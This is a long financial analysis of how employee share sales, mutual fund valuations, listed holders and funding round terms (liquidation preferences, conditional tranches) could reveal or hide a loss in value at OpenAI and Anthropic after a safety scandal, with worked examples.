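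Tax can also affect how many shares employees sell, whatever they think of the company. Particle's *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that many employees moved some of their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give the donor a tax benefit now and let the money go to charities later. Employees who plan to give shares away have less reason to sell them. Tax can also increase sales, because some employees owe tax on shares before they can turn them into cash.

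A change in how much stock employees sell after a safety failure would be hard to interpret without a stable baseline, and OpenAI doesn't have one. It raised the limit per employee from $10 million to $30 million for the 2025 sale, so employees could have sold more than in the previous sale even if their opinion of the company had not changed.

The date of the valuation also needs checking. Ghaffary's report for Bloomberg, published as the October 2025 sale closed, gives a valuation of $500 billion. Particle gives about $400 billion for the same sale, and The Cryptonomist gives $852 billion, which is the valuation from the March 2026 funding round. Anyone who relied on The Cryptonomist would conclude that OpenAI's value had not changed between its 2025 and 2026 sales, although the stated valuation had risen by 70%.

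### OpenAI's purchase of its own shares in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares itself, without outside investors. It had been preparing the deal since its March funding round, according to 金融界, and kept that round's valuation of $852 billion. The tender price therefore did not reflect the spring slump in second-hand prices or the recovery by July, and it would not have reflected any reaction to safety news that summer.

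An outside investor who buys shares at an $852 billion valuation loses money if the company is worth less. OpenAI would also have lost money by overpaying, but it had other reasons to accept the loss. If its shares were really worth 10% less, it would have overpaid its staff by about $700 million while avoiding a published valuation some $85 billion lower. 金融界 reports that Sam Altman had told advisers he would not accept a listing below $1 trillion, and a lower price in the employee sale would have made that figure harder to reach. The 10% example shows how cheaply a company can support its valuation, though there is no evidence that OpenAI overpaid on purpose.

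A lack of other buyers is only one possible reason OpenAI bought the shares. Some large investors had privately complained about how fast it was spending money, and demand for its second-hand shares had been weak in the spring. But OpenAI had just raised $122 billion and could easily afford the purchase. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* suggests the company may have been in no hurry to list, since employees could now get cash without a listing. The SEC's shorter window, available only when the company is the buyer, may also have encouraged OpenAI to buy the shares itself. However, employees often pay more tax when their employer is the buyer, which could have discouraged some from selling. Neither 金融界 nor CTech gives a ceiling for the sale, so the crude 64% calculation from 2025 cannot be repeated.

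### The sale that survived Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's best-known crisis began during a tender offer. Fortune (2023) reported on 19 October that the company was negotiating a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times its valuation that April. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Greg Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

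By the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. Altman returned on 22 November, and The Information reported that the sale was again expected to go ahead at a valuation of $86 billion. Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, possibly more. One member, Sound Ventures, had committed about $100 million before the dismissal, but it was unclear whether it would still take part.

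PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans Share Sale Following Leadership Turmoil* quotes Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, as saying the company was "the same or better off" after the turmoil. Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor, thought the episode had hurt OpenAI's valuation. OpenAI gave employees an extra month, until 5 January, to decide whether to sell, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the sale had closed at the planned price by mid-February 2024.

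The buyers' willingness to pay the old price shows that they still thought OpenAI was worth at least $86 billion, but it doesn't prove that the crisis cost the company nothing. They may have valued it much more highly. By February OpenAI had discussed raising money at a valuation of more than $100 billion. If the buyers had thought the company was worth $115 billion before the dismissal and $100 billion afterwards, their valuation would have fallen by 13%, and they would still have been glad to pay the old price.

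The completed sale also came three months after the dismissal, when Altman was back in charge and OpenAI had just unveiled its video generator, Sora, so its price doesn't show what investors would have paid during the five days when he was out and many of the staff might have followed him. The sellers' pessimism that weekend is better evidence of an immediate reaction, though it comes from three people and includes no price.

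Reports differ even on the final valuation. Maginative put it at $80 billion, which would be a 7% loss from October's $86 billion. Bloomberg, which had followed the deal since October, reported no change in the price.

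## Valuations reported by mutual funds and the share prices of listed holders

OpenAI sets the price in its employee share sales, but outside investors value their OpenAI shares themselves in their own accounts. US mutual funds must publish these valuations, called marks, even when nobody is trading the shares. Economists have collected thousands of marks from funds' filings, so marks are unusually easy to test.

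### Why funds price unlisted shares every day

Investors can buy or sell shares in a US mutual fund at the end of each trading day. The price is the fund's net asset value (NAV), which is the value of everything the fund owns, minus its debts, divided by the number of fund shares. To calculate it, the fund needs a value for every holding, including the unlisted ones.

A wrong value moves money from one investor to another. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and $1,000 of assets, including $100 of stock in an AI company. If the AI stock is worth only $50, each fund share is worth $9.50, but the fund still pays $10 a share to anyone who leaves. An investor who sells 50 shares takes out $25 too much, and the 50 remaining shares are worth $9 each.

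A fund values listed shares at the day's closing price. For unlisted shares, US law requires "fair value as determined in good faith by the board of directors". According to *Discretionary NAVs* (Cederburg and Stoughton, 2018), this gives funds wide discretion. A fund may compare the company with listed ones or forecast its earnings. It must publish the resulting value but does not have to disclose the exact method.

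Many fund families leave the valuation of startup holdings to a committee independent of the people who pick investments, according to Griffith's *No, Mutual Funds Aren’t “Dumb Money” Startup Investors* (2017). These committees consider revenue growth, competition and the price others paid in later funding rounds, according to Fortune's *These Mutual Funds Have Been Juicing Their Returns With Unicorn Stakes* (2016). Fund managers don't take part in the discussion, but they still benefit from higher valuations because management fees tend to rise with the value of the assets.

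### The delay in revising a mark and the delay in publishing it

Suppose a scandal breaks at an AI company on 10 July. If the committee cuts its mark the next day, the fund's NAV falls at once, but the new mark first appears in the fund's list of holdings for 30 September. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes rules that gave funds up to 60 days to publish that list, so the public might not see the cut until 29 November, 142 days after the scandal. If the committee waits until October, the cut might not become public until 1 March.

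Some fund families, including Fidelity, report their holdings every month, which shortens the wait, but each report still gives values for only a single date. If a fund reports a mark of $100 on 30 June and $90 on 30 September, an outsider can't tell whether its valuation committee lowered the mark before or after an event on 10 July.

The daily NAV is more timely, but one unlisted company is usually too small a part of the fund to have a visible effect. In August 2026, Fidelity Select Technology had 3.2% of its assets in Anthropic, the largest proportion of any Fidelity fund (Welch, 2026, *How Fidelity Built Its Anthropic Bet*). A 10% cut in the fund's valuation of Anthropic would have lowered its NAV by 0.32%, which a technology fund can easily gain or lose on a quiet day.

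Other holders can take much longer to publish their valuations. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported a valuation by the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The figure was for 31 December 2025, so it predated the March funding round and the spring slump in demand for second-hand shares.

### How often marks change and how much funds disagree

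Agarwal and colleagues built their dataset largely by hand from funds' filings. Two funds may report different prices for the same company simply because they own different classes of shares, so the researchers identified the funding round in which the company had issued each share. The table compares their 2019 draft with Agarwal, Barber and colleagues' 2021 draft of *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, which added two years of data.

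| | 2019 draft | 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2016 | 2010–2018 |
| Mutual funds | 204 | 235 |
| Unlisted companies | 135 | 199 |
| Average time before a mark changed | 2.5 quarters | 2.3 quarters |
| Quarters with no change | 48.6% | 46% |
| Average disagreement between fund families | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Later funding rounds | 59 | 96 |
| Average price rise at those rounds | 51% | 47% |

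Mutual fund families leave their valuations of private companies unchanged in almost half of all quarters, compared with only 0.4% of quarters for listed shares. If a fund's valuation of OpenAI doesn't change in the quarter after a scandal, that is therefore very weak evidence that the scandal did no damage.

The study measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the fund families' marks divided by their average. If two families value the same share at $19 and $22, their disagreement is 10.3%. In the 2019 draft, disagreement was below 6% in half of cases and above 25% in a tenth. Funds within the same family almost never disagreed, because one committee usually sets the mark for all of them. The 50 Fidelity funds that owned Anthropic shares in 2026 therefore count as a single opinion.

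Three funds that apparently bought the same class of Airbnb shares in April 2014 illustrate both findings. Each paid $40.71 a share. By December, a Morgan Stanley fund had raised its valuation to $50.41, while funds run by Fidelity and Thrivent still reported $40.71. All three raised their valuations sharply around mid-2015, when Airbnb sold new shares at $90.09. Their valuations then diverged over the next year, until all three reported $105 after another funding round in September 2016.

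The larger sample shows the same cycle. In the quarter before a new funding round, 90% of marks were more than 1% away from the price investors were about to pay. That figure fell to 40% in the quarter of the round and rose to 79% a year later. The jumps were large enough to show up in funds' daily returns. In the 2019 draft, funds with a stake in the company beat their benchmarks by 0.43% on average in the ten days after a round began.

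Almost all of this evidence concerns good news. Only six of the 96 later rounds in the 2021 draft were priced below the previous round, so the study provides little evidence about how quickly funds recognise a loss. In one discouraging example from 2010, the Firsthand Technology Value Fund had nearly 10% of its assets in SoloPower, a solar company, which it valued at more than four times the purchase price. When SoloPower raised money that December at the same price as in its previous round, the fund cut its valuation by more than 70%.

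Large investors probably react sooner. They often have a contractual right to regular financial statements, and the journal version of *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) found that fund families with better access revised their marks more often when there was no public news. Such a family might hear about a safety failure privately and cut its mark before any newspaper reports it, so comparing its marks before and after the story would miss the loss. A cut that follows a scandal could also be wrongly attributed to it, because marks take up to two further quarters to absorb stock market movements and the cut may be a late response to an earlier fall in share prices.

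### Whether fund families time their markups

A fund near the top of the annual performance rankings has a reason to raise its valuations before year-end, because a high rank attracts new money. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this in their 2019 draft. Among funds in the top fifth after nine months, returns beat benchmarks by 0.49% in the five days after a fourth-quarter funding round, compared with 0.27% after rounds earlier in the year. Lower-ranked funds showed no such increase. They suspected that fund families held back some gains until their best funds could use them.

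The 2023 version reached a different conclusion. It tested whether access to information, the risk of lawsuits, and deliberate management of net asset value influence how fund families set valuations, and found support only for access to information.

The year-end finding may have been fragile. It relied on funds that held both companies that raised money in the first nine months of the year and companies that raised money in the last three. Few funds did, and the bottom fifth of the rankings contained only eight. The 2021 draft, with 37 more funding rounds, had already dropped the finding from its abstract. The extra data may have weakened the pattern, or the team may have changed its tests. The original explanation was also awkward, because a fund family uses one mark for all its funds and so could not raise its star fund's NAV without raising the mark in every other fund that held the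 same shares.

Cederburg and Stoughton looked for strategic pricing in a different way, using 152 funds with stakes in 314 unlisted companies. Funds reported higher returns on their unlisted shares in periods when the rest of the portfolio was beating its benchmark. In their model, a fund does best by keeping unlisted shares near a particular proportion of its portfolio. That proportion falls if the fund's listed shares rise, or if new money arrives and the fund spends it on listed shares, so the fund raises its marks, the values it reports for its unlisted shares. The model predicts that marks follow both performance and inflows of new money, but the evidence on how funds set their marks covers only performance.

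This result need not involve any strategy, so it is compatible with the 2023 paper. A fund with many technology shares tends to beat a broad benchmark when technology shares do well, and startups usually become more valuable at the same time. Whatever the cause, two fund families could respond differently to the same scandal because one had a better quarter in the stock market.

### Why an inflated mark can hide bad news

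Funds also tend to value older preferred shares as if they carried the same rights as the newest ones. In *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023) measured the resulting error with an option-pricing model. They assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price and worked out the value of the whole company that this price implied, given what each class of share would receive at different sale prices. They then used the company's value to calculate the value of the older shares.

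In one example, new investors pay $2 a share. The model values an older preferred share at $1.36 and a common share at $1.26, mainly because the newest investors have a liquidation preference, which entitles them to be paid before other shareholders in a sale. Across the real companies in the study, funds marked their older shares an average of 43% above the model's value. By the model, the newest shares were worth 48% more than the older ones, so funds were treating the two as nearly equal.

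Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions, which include an annual volatility of 90% and, for later funding rounds, an expected wait of three years before investors can cash out. The team calculated that the gap would close only if volatility exceeded 300% or the wait exceeded 15 years. The assumptions describe a typical startup, but OpenAI is far larger and may list in 2027. Preferred shares normally convert into common shares in a listing and are then worth the same, so treating OpenAI's share classes as equal may be a smaller mistake than it would be for a typical startup.

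The error matters for measuring reputational losses because a scandal makes a failure or a low-priced sale more likely, and in those outcomes older shares receive less than newer ones. Suppose an older share is worth $100 and a fund marks it at $143. If a scandal then cuts the share's true value to $80 and the fund doesn't change its mark, the mark shows no loss and the overvaluation grows from 43% to 79%.

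Now suppose the company holds a down round, which is a funding round at a lower share price than the one before, and the fund reduces its overvaluation to 20%. The new mark is $96, a fall of 33%, although the share's value fell only 20%. The study found that overvaluation shrank after down rounds. A fund's marks can therefore fail to reflect a loss for months and then overstate it.

Funds seem to make this error in good faith. When they bought older shares second-hand, the first value they reported was also well above the model's value, and it was probably close to what they had just paid. A fund deliberately inflating its marks would have no reason to overpay.

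### Uber's markdowns in 2017

Mutual funds sometimes mark down their shares in a troubled company without a new funding round. In February 2017 a former Uber engineer published an account of sexual harassment at the company, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned in June. By the start of August, mutual funds had marked down their Uber shares, and Griffith was answering readers' questions about how the funds had arrived at their figures.

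The markdowns can't be read as the cost of the harassment scandal alone. Uber was also losing money and fighting a lawsuit over self-driving technology, and funds did not have to publish how much of each markdown they attributed to each problem.

Fund families are harder to compare because they update their valuations at different times. When Uber's value roughly doubled in late 2014, Hartford raised its mark in November but BlackRock waited until January, and Cederburg and Stoughton found that BlackRock's marks generally followed Hartford's. If the same delay occurred after a scandal, someone who compared the two families in the first month might mistake BlackRock's slower update for greater confidence in the company.

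### Recent marks for Anthropic and OpenAI

Fidelity's latest disclosed mark before Anthropic's listing valued the company at about $1.35 trillion, according to Welch. This was 40% above the $965 billion valuation in Anthropic's last funding round, so Fidelity had not simply copied that figure. The revision fits the finding that large investors revise their marks more often, since Fidelity had about $5 billion in Anthropic and had joined every round since March 2025. The mark was also close to Caplight's September valuation of $1.4 trillion, but the two figures are not independent evidence if Fidelity's committee was looking at the same second-hand trades as Caplight.

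There are fewer fund valuations to compare for OpenAI. *Which Funds Have the Largest Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI* (Welch, 2026) reports that mutual fund firms held an estimated $3.5 billion in OpenAI at the end of September, about a quarter of what they held in Anthropic. Capital Group held $1.7 billion and Fidelity $1.1 billion, together 80% of the total. The true total is probably higher, because T. Rowe Price does not give Morningstar details of its funds' individual unlisted holdings. One of its funds had about 0.69% of its assets in OpenAI in June.

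These amounts do not show which fund family values OpenAI more highly, because Capital Group may own more shares. To find a mark, an observer has to divide the value of a holding in a fund's filing by the number of shares held.

If two fund families disagreed about OpenAI by as much as was typical in the academic sample, one might value it at $790 billion and the other at $914 billion, around an average of $852 billion. An analyst who switched from the higher valuation to the lower one would see a false loss of 14%, about as large as the gap between Forge's and Hiive's prices in April.

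### Listed companies that own a stake

The shares of a listed owner trade every day, which avoids both the committee's delay and the filing delay. They are also expensive to manipulate. The difficulty is that the owner has other assets:

Change in the owner's value = proportion of its value in the stake × change in the stake's value

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that bought shares from OpenAI's employees in 2024 and 2025, is an obvious listed holder to examine. If OpenAI made up 20% of SoftBank's value, a scandal that cut OpenAI's value by 5% should lower SoftBank's share price by 1%. But SoftBank also holds shares in the chip designer Arm, and a change in Arm's share price could easily cancel or double that fall.

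A loss at OpenAI would be even harder to detect in Microsoft's share price. Microsoft's reported 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $230 billion at the March 2026 valuation. If Microsoft were worth $4 trillion, the stake would be just under 6% of that, and a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would lower Microsoft's share price by about 0.3%.

Estimating OpenAI's loss from an owner's share price multiplies any error. If SoftBank fell by 1% for some unrelated reason on the day of the scandal, an observer who blamed OpenAI would infer that OpenAI had lost 5% of its value. The same mistake with Microsoft would suggest a loss of about 17%.

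Large technology companies also have other ties to the AI developers they invest in. Microsoft sells computing power to OpenAI and uses its models, so a scandal at OpenAI could reduce Microsoft's business as well as the value of its stake. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic but competes with it through Google. If a safety failure at Anthropic led customers to switch to Google's models, Alphabet's shares might even rise.

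Investors may also value an investment group at less than its assets are worth, perhaps because they dislike its debts or distrust its management. If that discount widened from 20% to 21%, the group's shares would fall by 1.25% even if the value of its holdings stayed the same. That fall is larger than the one caused by the OpenAI scandal in the SoftBank example.

### Listed funds

Some listed funds hold a larger share of their assets in unlisted AI companies than most mutual funds do. The Tema Photonics & Optical ETF had more than 9% of its assets in Anthropic, according to Welch. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) trades throughout the day like an ordinary share. Its price usually stays close to its net asset value (NAV) because large dealers can exchange its shares for the underlying assets, or the reverse. The NAV includes the fund's own valuation of Anthropic, so the ETF's price can reflect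 current prices for its listed holdings but a months-old valuation of Anthropic.

A closed-end fund has a fixed number of shares, and investors who want to leave must sell theirs to other investors, so the share price can differ widely from the fund's net asset value per share. People who can't buy OpenAI shares directly may pay far more for such a fund than its assets are worth, and this premium can change faster than the value of the assets.

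Suppose a closed-end fund owns $10 of assets per share, including $2 of OpenAI stock, and trades at $15, a premium of 50%. A scandal then cuts OpenAI's value by 5%, and the fund's NAV falls to $9.90. The price depends on what happens to the premium:

| Premium after the scandal | Price of the fund | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $14.36 | −4.3% |
| 50% | $14.85 | −1.0% |
| 55% | $15.35 | +2.3% |

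The fund's price reflects the 1% loss accurately only if the premium doesn't change. The scandal might reduce the premium by making buyers less eager to own AI companies, and part of the extra fall would then be a real reaction to the news. But the premium can also shrink for reasons that are good for the company. A fund that owned Anthropic shares could have lost part of its premium when Anthropic listed in November 2026, because investors could then buy the shares directly.

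## Funding rounds: headline prices, down rounds and liquidation preferences

Mutual funds often value their shares in a company at the price of its latest funding round, and companies often use the same price when they organise employee share sales. The price is worth taking seriously because investors commit large sums at it. But investors usually agree on the price weeks before the round appears in public records, and they may accept a high price in return for terms that protect them if the company does badly.

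### When investors fix the price

A round starts with talks between the company and one or two lead investors. Once they agree on a price, they write it into a term sheet, which is mostly non-binding. Lawyers then draft a purchase agreement that commits both sides, and at the closing the investors pay and receive their shares. A large round may have several closings months apart, usually at the same price. The company can announce the round at any of these stages.

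Forge dates OpenAI's last completed round to 31 March 2026, but investors had fixed the price by 27 February. According to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), its board approved the investment on 20 February, and SoftBank signed a week later at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If a scandal had broken on 10 March, Forge's date would make it look as if investors had agreed to pay full price three weeks after the news, when they had agreed to it before the news broke.

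SoftBank promised its $30 billion in three equal parts, due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms that it made the July payment under the February agreement, so the payment isn't evidence of what SoftBank thought OpenAI was worth in July.

A payment made months after the price was agreed can look like a fall in value. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of about $300 billion, including the new money. It paid the last $22.5 billion that December, Zawya reports, two months after OpenAI's employees had sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Anyone who mistook the December payment for a newly priced investment would have concluded that OpenAI's valuation had fallen by 40%.

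Amazon could produce the same illusion on a larger scale. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, disclosed that the company would buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares by the end of March and another $35 billion later. It can buy the later shares at any time until the end of 2028, and must buy them if OpenAI lists in the United States or reaches certain milestones. The price is fixed at $687.69 a share. OpenAI's funding in November 2026 implied a price of about $1,009, so Amazon would now pay 32% less per share without OpenAI having lost any value.

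### Money that depends on conditions

Investors can also protect themselves by releasing money only if the company meets conditions. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a second payment of up to $30 billion if OpenAI reorganised how it divided its profits among investors by the end of 2025 (or slightly later in some circumstances), and $10 billion if it did not. Missing the deadline would have reduced OpenAI's funding by $20 billion without changing the agreed valuation of $260 billion before the new money.

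Amazon's $35 billion commitment to OpenAI also has conditions. GeekWire found that Amazon had blacked out the milestones and the events that could end its obligation. The commitment also lapses if the two companies end a separate agreement to develop products together. A scandal that drove Amazon out of that agreement could therefore cost OpenAI $35 billion in funding, a loss that would not show up in a share price.

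Headline valuations include promised investment before it arrives. At the end of March, SoftBank still owed $20 billion of the new investment counted in OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and another $35 billion from Amazon was not yet due. Counting only money due by then, the valuation was at most $797 billion.

### What preferred shareholders are promised

The best-known protection is the liquidation preference, which investors negotiate as a multiple of what they paid. Suppose a company with 90 million common shares sells 10 million preferred shares at $100 each, raising $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $10 billion. If the company later sells for $1.2 billion, new investors with a 1x preference get their $1 billion back first, and the common holders share the remaining $200 million. With a 2x preference, the new investors could claim up to $2 billion, so they would receive the full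 $1.2 billion.

In a sale at a higher price, investors' payout depends on whether their shares are participating. Holders of non-participating shares must choose between taking their preference and converting to common shares. In a $20 billion sale they would convert, because a tenth of the price is $2 billion, which is more than their $1 billion preference. Holders of participating shares would receive the $1 billion preference plus a tenth of the remaining $19 billion, for a total of $2.9 billion.

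Seniority sets the order of payment among groups of preferred shareholders. If newer and older investors each have a $1 billion preference and the company sells for $1.2 billion, the two groups get $600 million each if they rank equally. If the newer investors rank first, they get $1 billion and the older investors get $200 million.

Some investors also receive extra shares if the company later sells stock more cheaply. Under a "full ratchet", an investor who paid $100 is treated as having paid the new price. After a round at $80, each preferred share converts into 1.25 common shares. A gentler version takes account of how many cheap shares the company sold:

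New conversion price = old price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (existing shares + new shares)

If a company with 100 million shares sells 10 million more at $80, it raises $800 million, which would have bought 8 million shares at $100. The conversion price falls from $100 to $98.18 ($100 × 108/110), so each preferred share converts into about 1.02 common shares. Either guarantee dilutes the common holders, including founders and staff, which gives them another reason to avoid a down round.

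### How better terms can hide a fall in value

Suppose the same company will sell for either $20 billion or $1.2 billion. New investors want an average payout of $150 for every $100 they put in, because they must wait years and may lose money.

Before a scandal, the good and bad futures are equally likely. A non-participating preferred share with a 1x preference pays $200 in the good future and $100 in the bad one. Investors pay $100 a share for this average payout of $150.

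The scandal then cuts the chance of the good future to 37.5%. On the old terms, investors would pay only about $84 a share, and the company would have to announce a down round. Instead it offers a 2x preference. The preferred share then pays $200 in the good future and $120 in the bad one, which again averages $150, so investors still pay $100. The last row is the average payout on a common share divided by 1.5, which gives common holders the same return as the new investors.

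| | Before the scandal, 1x | After the scandal, 1x | After the scandal, 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a preferred share | $100 | $84 | $100 |
| Headline valuation | $10 billion | $8.6 billion | $10 billion |
| Preferred share, good future | $200 | $196 | $200 |
| Preferred share, bad future | $100 | $84 | $120 |
| Common share, good future | $200 | $196 | $200 |
| Common share, bad future | $2.22 | $2.22 | $0 |
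| Value of a common share today | $67 | $50 | $50 |

The two rounds at $100 have the same headline valuation, but a common share is worth 26% less in the second. Common holders end up with $50 whether the company accepts the lower price or concedes the 2x preference, and the new investors do equally well on average either way. The company's only gain from conceding the preference is that its headline valuation doesn't fall.

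An observer can check a round's liquidation preferences because US companies set them out in a certificate of incorporation, a legal filing from which firms such as Forge collect terms. Side letters and commercial contracts signed alongside a round are harder to obtain, and those Amazon signed became partly public only because Amazon is listed.

### How much headline valuations overstate

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev used these certificates and found that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value. Their model works back from the price of the newest shares, much like the one Agarwal and colleagues applied to fund marks. The gap varied widely, and in 14 of the 135 companies the reported valuation was more than double the fair value.

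The National Bureau of Economic Research version of *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* covers 135 companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Special terms for recent investors were common: 14% of the companies guaranteed them a return in a stock market listing, 24% let them veto a listing at a low price, and 32% ranked them ahead of all other investors. Common shares were overvalued by 58%. After correction, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

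The payments company Square, which listed in November 2015, offers a rough check on the model. Institutional Investor's *Mutual Funds’ Unicorn Problem* compared Square's headline valuation of $6 billion and the model's $2.2 billion with its value of about $3 billion at the listing. The model was closer, though about 27% too low. Square's prospects may have changed between its last private round and the listing, so this single case can't settle how accurate the model is.

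One weakness is the assumption that the newest investors paid a fair price and received only shares in return. When Amazon invested in OpenAI, OpenAI also expanded its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years and committed to using large quantities of Amazon's own chips. If Amazon paid extra for the shares to win that business, even a model that handled every preference correctly would overvalue OpenAI.

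The results, like those of Agarwal and colleagues, also depend on the assumed volatility and the expected wait, so the overstatement should shrink when a successful listing is near. Part of the overstatement comes from counting stock options that the company has not yet granted. This inflates the valuation but need not distort a comparison of valuations before and after bad news, provided the company doesn't enlarge the option pool in between.

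In the example above, the $10 billion headline price overstates the company's value by about 42% before the scandal and 82% after it. An observer who corrected both headline prices by Gornall and Strebulaev's average of 48% would still find no loss.

### How common down rounds and protective terms are

Down rounds have become less common since the slump in startup valuations that began in 2022. Carta's *State of Private Markets* for the first quarter of 2026 shows that they fell from a peak of 22% of rounds in 2023 to below 12%. Carta had reported just under 14% for the last quarter of 2025, then the lowest rate in three years.

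The reported share of deals that are down rounds depends heavily on which companies a data firm counts. Stout (2025), using PitchBook data, found that 10.9% of deals in the third quarter of 2025 were down rounds. JD Supra's *Q3 2025 Venture Beacon* reported a rate above 28% for the same quarter among companies raising their third or later major round, up from 16% in the first half of the year. The second figure is the better guide for a mature company, although OpenAI is far larger than almost any company in either sample.

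Strong liquidation preferences are rarer still. JD Supra found multiples above 1x in fewer than 4% of deals, and Carta reports that preferences and participation rights were near multi-year lows in early 2026. If a company offered a 2x preference today, investors who read its certificate of incorporation would probably ask why.

The worked example is still plausible. Lincoln International's *Venture Valuation Primer* (2025) found that protective terms became more common in early 2025, especially in later rounds, and attributed this to companies' reluctance to raise money well below their earlier valuations. These terms had also peaked in late 2022 and early 2023, when startup valuations were falling, so they seem to spread when companies have the most reason to hide a drop in value.

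### Why a loss may never produce a down round

An unlisted company sets a new headline price only when it raises money. Companies that have lost value can put off raising money, so published down-round rates understate how many there are. Suppose 100 companies planned to raise money this year and 30 have lost value. If 20 of those 30 wait, only 10 of the remaining 80 rounds will be down rounds, or 12.5%. Lincoln International saw a similar delay in early 2025, when about a fifth of rounds were down rounds and stronger companies put off raising money.

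A company can delay a funding round by living off its cash or by borrowing. Lincoln International estimated that lenders to startups typically lent 10% to 20% of a company's value and earned 12% to 16% a year. The company in the worked example could have borrowed the whole $1 billion it needed and avoided setting a new price, though the interest would have been expensive.

It can also turn to its existing investors. Drawing on Carta's data, Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Fundraising Rises in 2025* links a difficult market for listings to a rise in late-stage bridge financings, which fund a company until a larger round or a listing. Existing investors often supply this money, and they have a reason to offer a generous price.

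SoftBank's position shows how strong that reason can be. It expected to own about 13% of OpenAI after its 2026 investments, a stake worth about $111 billion at the March valuation. Every quarter, it reports changes in the value of that stake as profits or losses. A new round priced 10% lower would force it to report a loss of about $11 billion. If it instead put in another $1 billion at the old price, it would overpay by only $100 million. There is no evidence that SoftBank has reasoned this way, but the incentive is a reason for outsiders to give more weight to a price that new investors have accepted.

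Some losses become visible only when the company goes public. Lincoln International found that the median listing in early 2025 valued the company below its last private round. Several years may pass between the two valuations, and other news in that time may have affected the price.

### OpenAI's rounds up to March 2026

Growth can hide a loss even when a company raises money often. Forge lists an OpenAI round at $67 a share in April 2023 and another at $150 in April 2024, with Sam Altman's dismissal in between. If the dismissal had reduced the company's value by 10%, the second price would have been $167 without it. The price would have more than doubled with or without that loss, and an observer could not have told from the price whether the loss had occurred.

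The terms of these rounds show no sign of a hidden concession. Forge lists a non-participating 1x preference for every OpenAI round since 2019, with all classes ranked equally and no cumulative dividends, so OpenAI didn't offer better preferences after the 2023 crisis. The 1x preference on the March 2026 shares would make little difference unless OpenAI sold for less than about $852 billion, because above that price the investors would do better by converting.

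Forge's list omits some protections, such as guarantees of extra shares. SoftBank's 2026 shares convert automatically into common shares in a listing, and its summary of the terms includes no minimum price. If that summary is complete, SoftBank has no guaranteed return in a listing and cannot veto one at a low price.

Amazon's filing confirms the March price. It paid $15 billion for 21,812,252 shares, which comes to $687.69 each, the same as Forge's figure.

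The price of $47.14 in Forge's December 2025 entry for OpenAI is probably too low by a factor of ten. At $471.40 a share, a valuation of $500 billion would imply about 1.06 billion shares, which falls between the counts implied by the rounds before and after it. But a misplaced decimal point in the price can't be the whole explanation, because Forge also lists 21.2 million shares and $1 billion raised in that round, which agree with a price of $47.14. If the true price was ten times higher, either OpenAI raised about $10 billion or it issued only 2.1 million shares. An analyst should leave the entry out until someone checks the certificate.

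### OpenAI's unfinished round of autumn 2026

In mid-September, investors approached OpenAI with an offer at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, Dina reports, while the company thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. By early December the round had partly closed:

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion wanted | Not set | Early talks |
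| Later in September | At least $1.4 trillion | $30 billion | OpenAI's asking price |
| 22 October | $1.25 trillion | Up to $30 billion | OpenAI asks for signatures within days |
| End of October | $1.25 trillion | About $20 billion | Some investors reduce their commitments |
| 6 November | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | First closing |
| 1 December | $1.25 trillion | Up to $20 billion sought | OpenAI gives investors more time |

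Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported that the $1.25 trillion valuation excluded the new money. The fair comparison for existing shareholders is therefore with March's $852 billion valuation, which included the money raised in that round. On the March share count, the price per share rose 47%, from $687.69 to about $1,009. The round will be recorded as a large increase, although OpenAI had cut its asking price by 11% in a few weeks.

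The investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round in October. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) named SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX as participants in the first closing. Both already owned OpenAI shares. OpenAI was also negotiating a deal for computing capacity from the Emirates, so the share price may not reflect everything the two sides exchanged. The liquidation preference on the new shares has not been published.

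Reports differ on how much OpenAI has raised. On 12 November, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) repeated CNBC's figure of $15 billion. In December, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) still put the total at about $11 billion, citing the *Financial Times*. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

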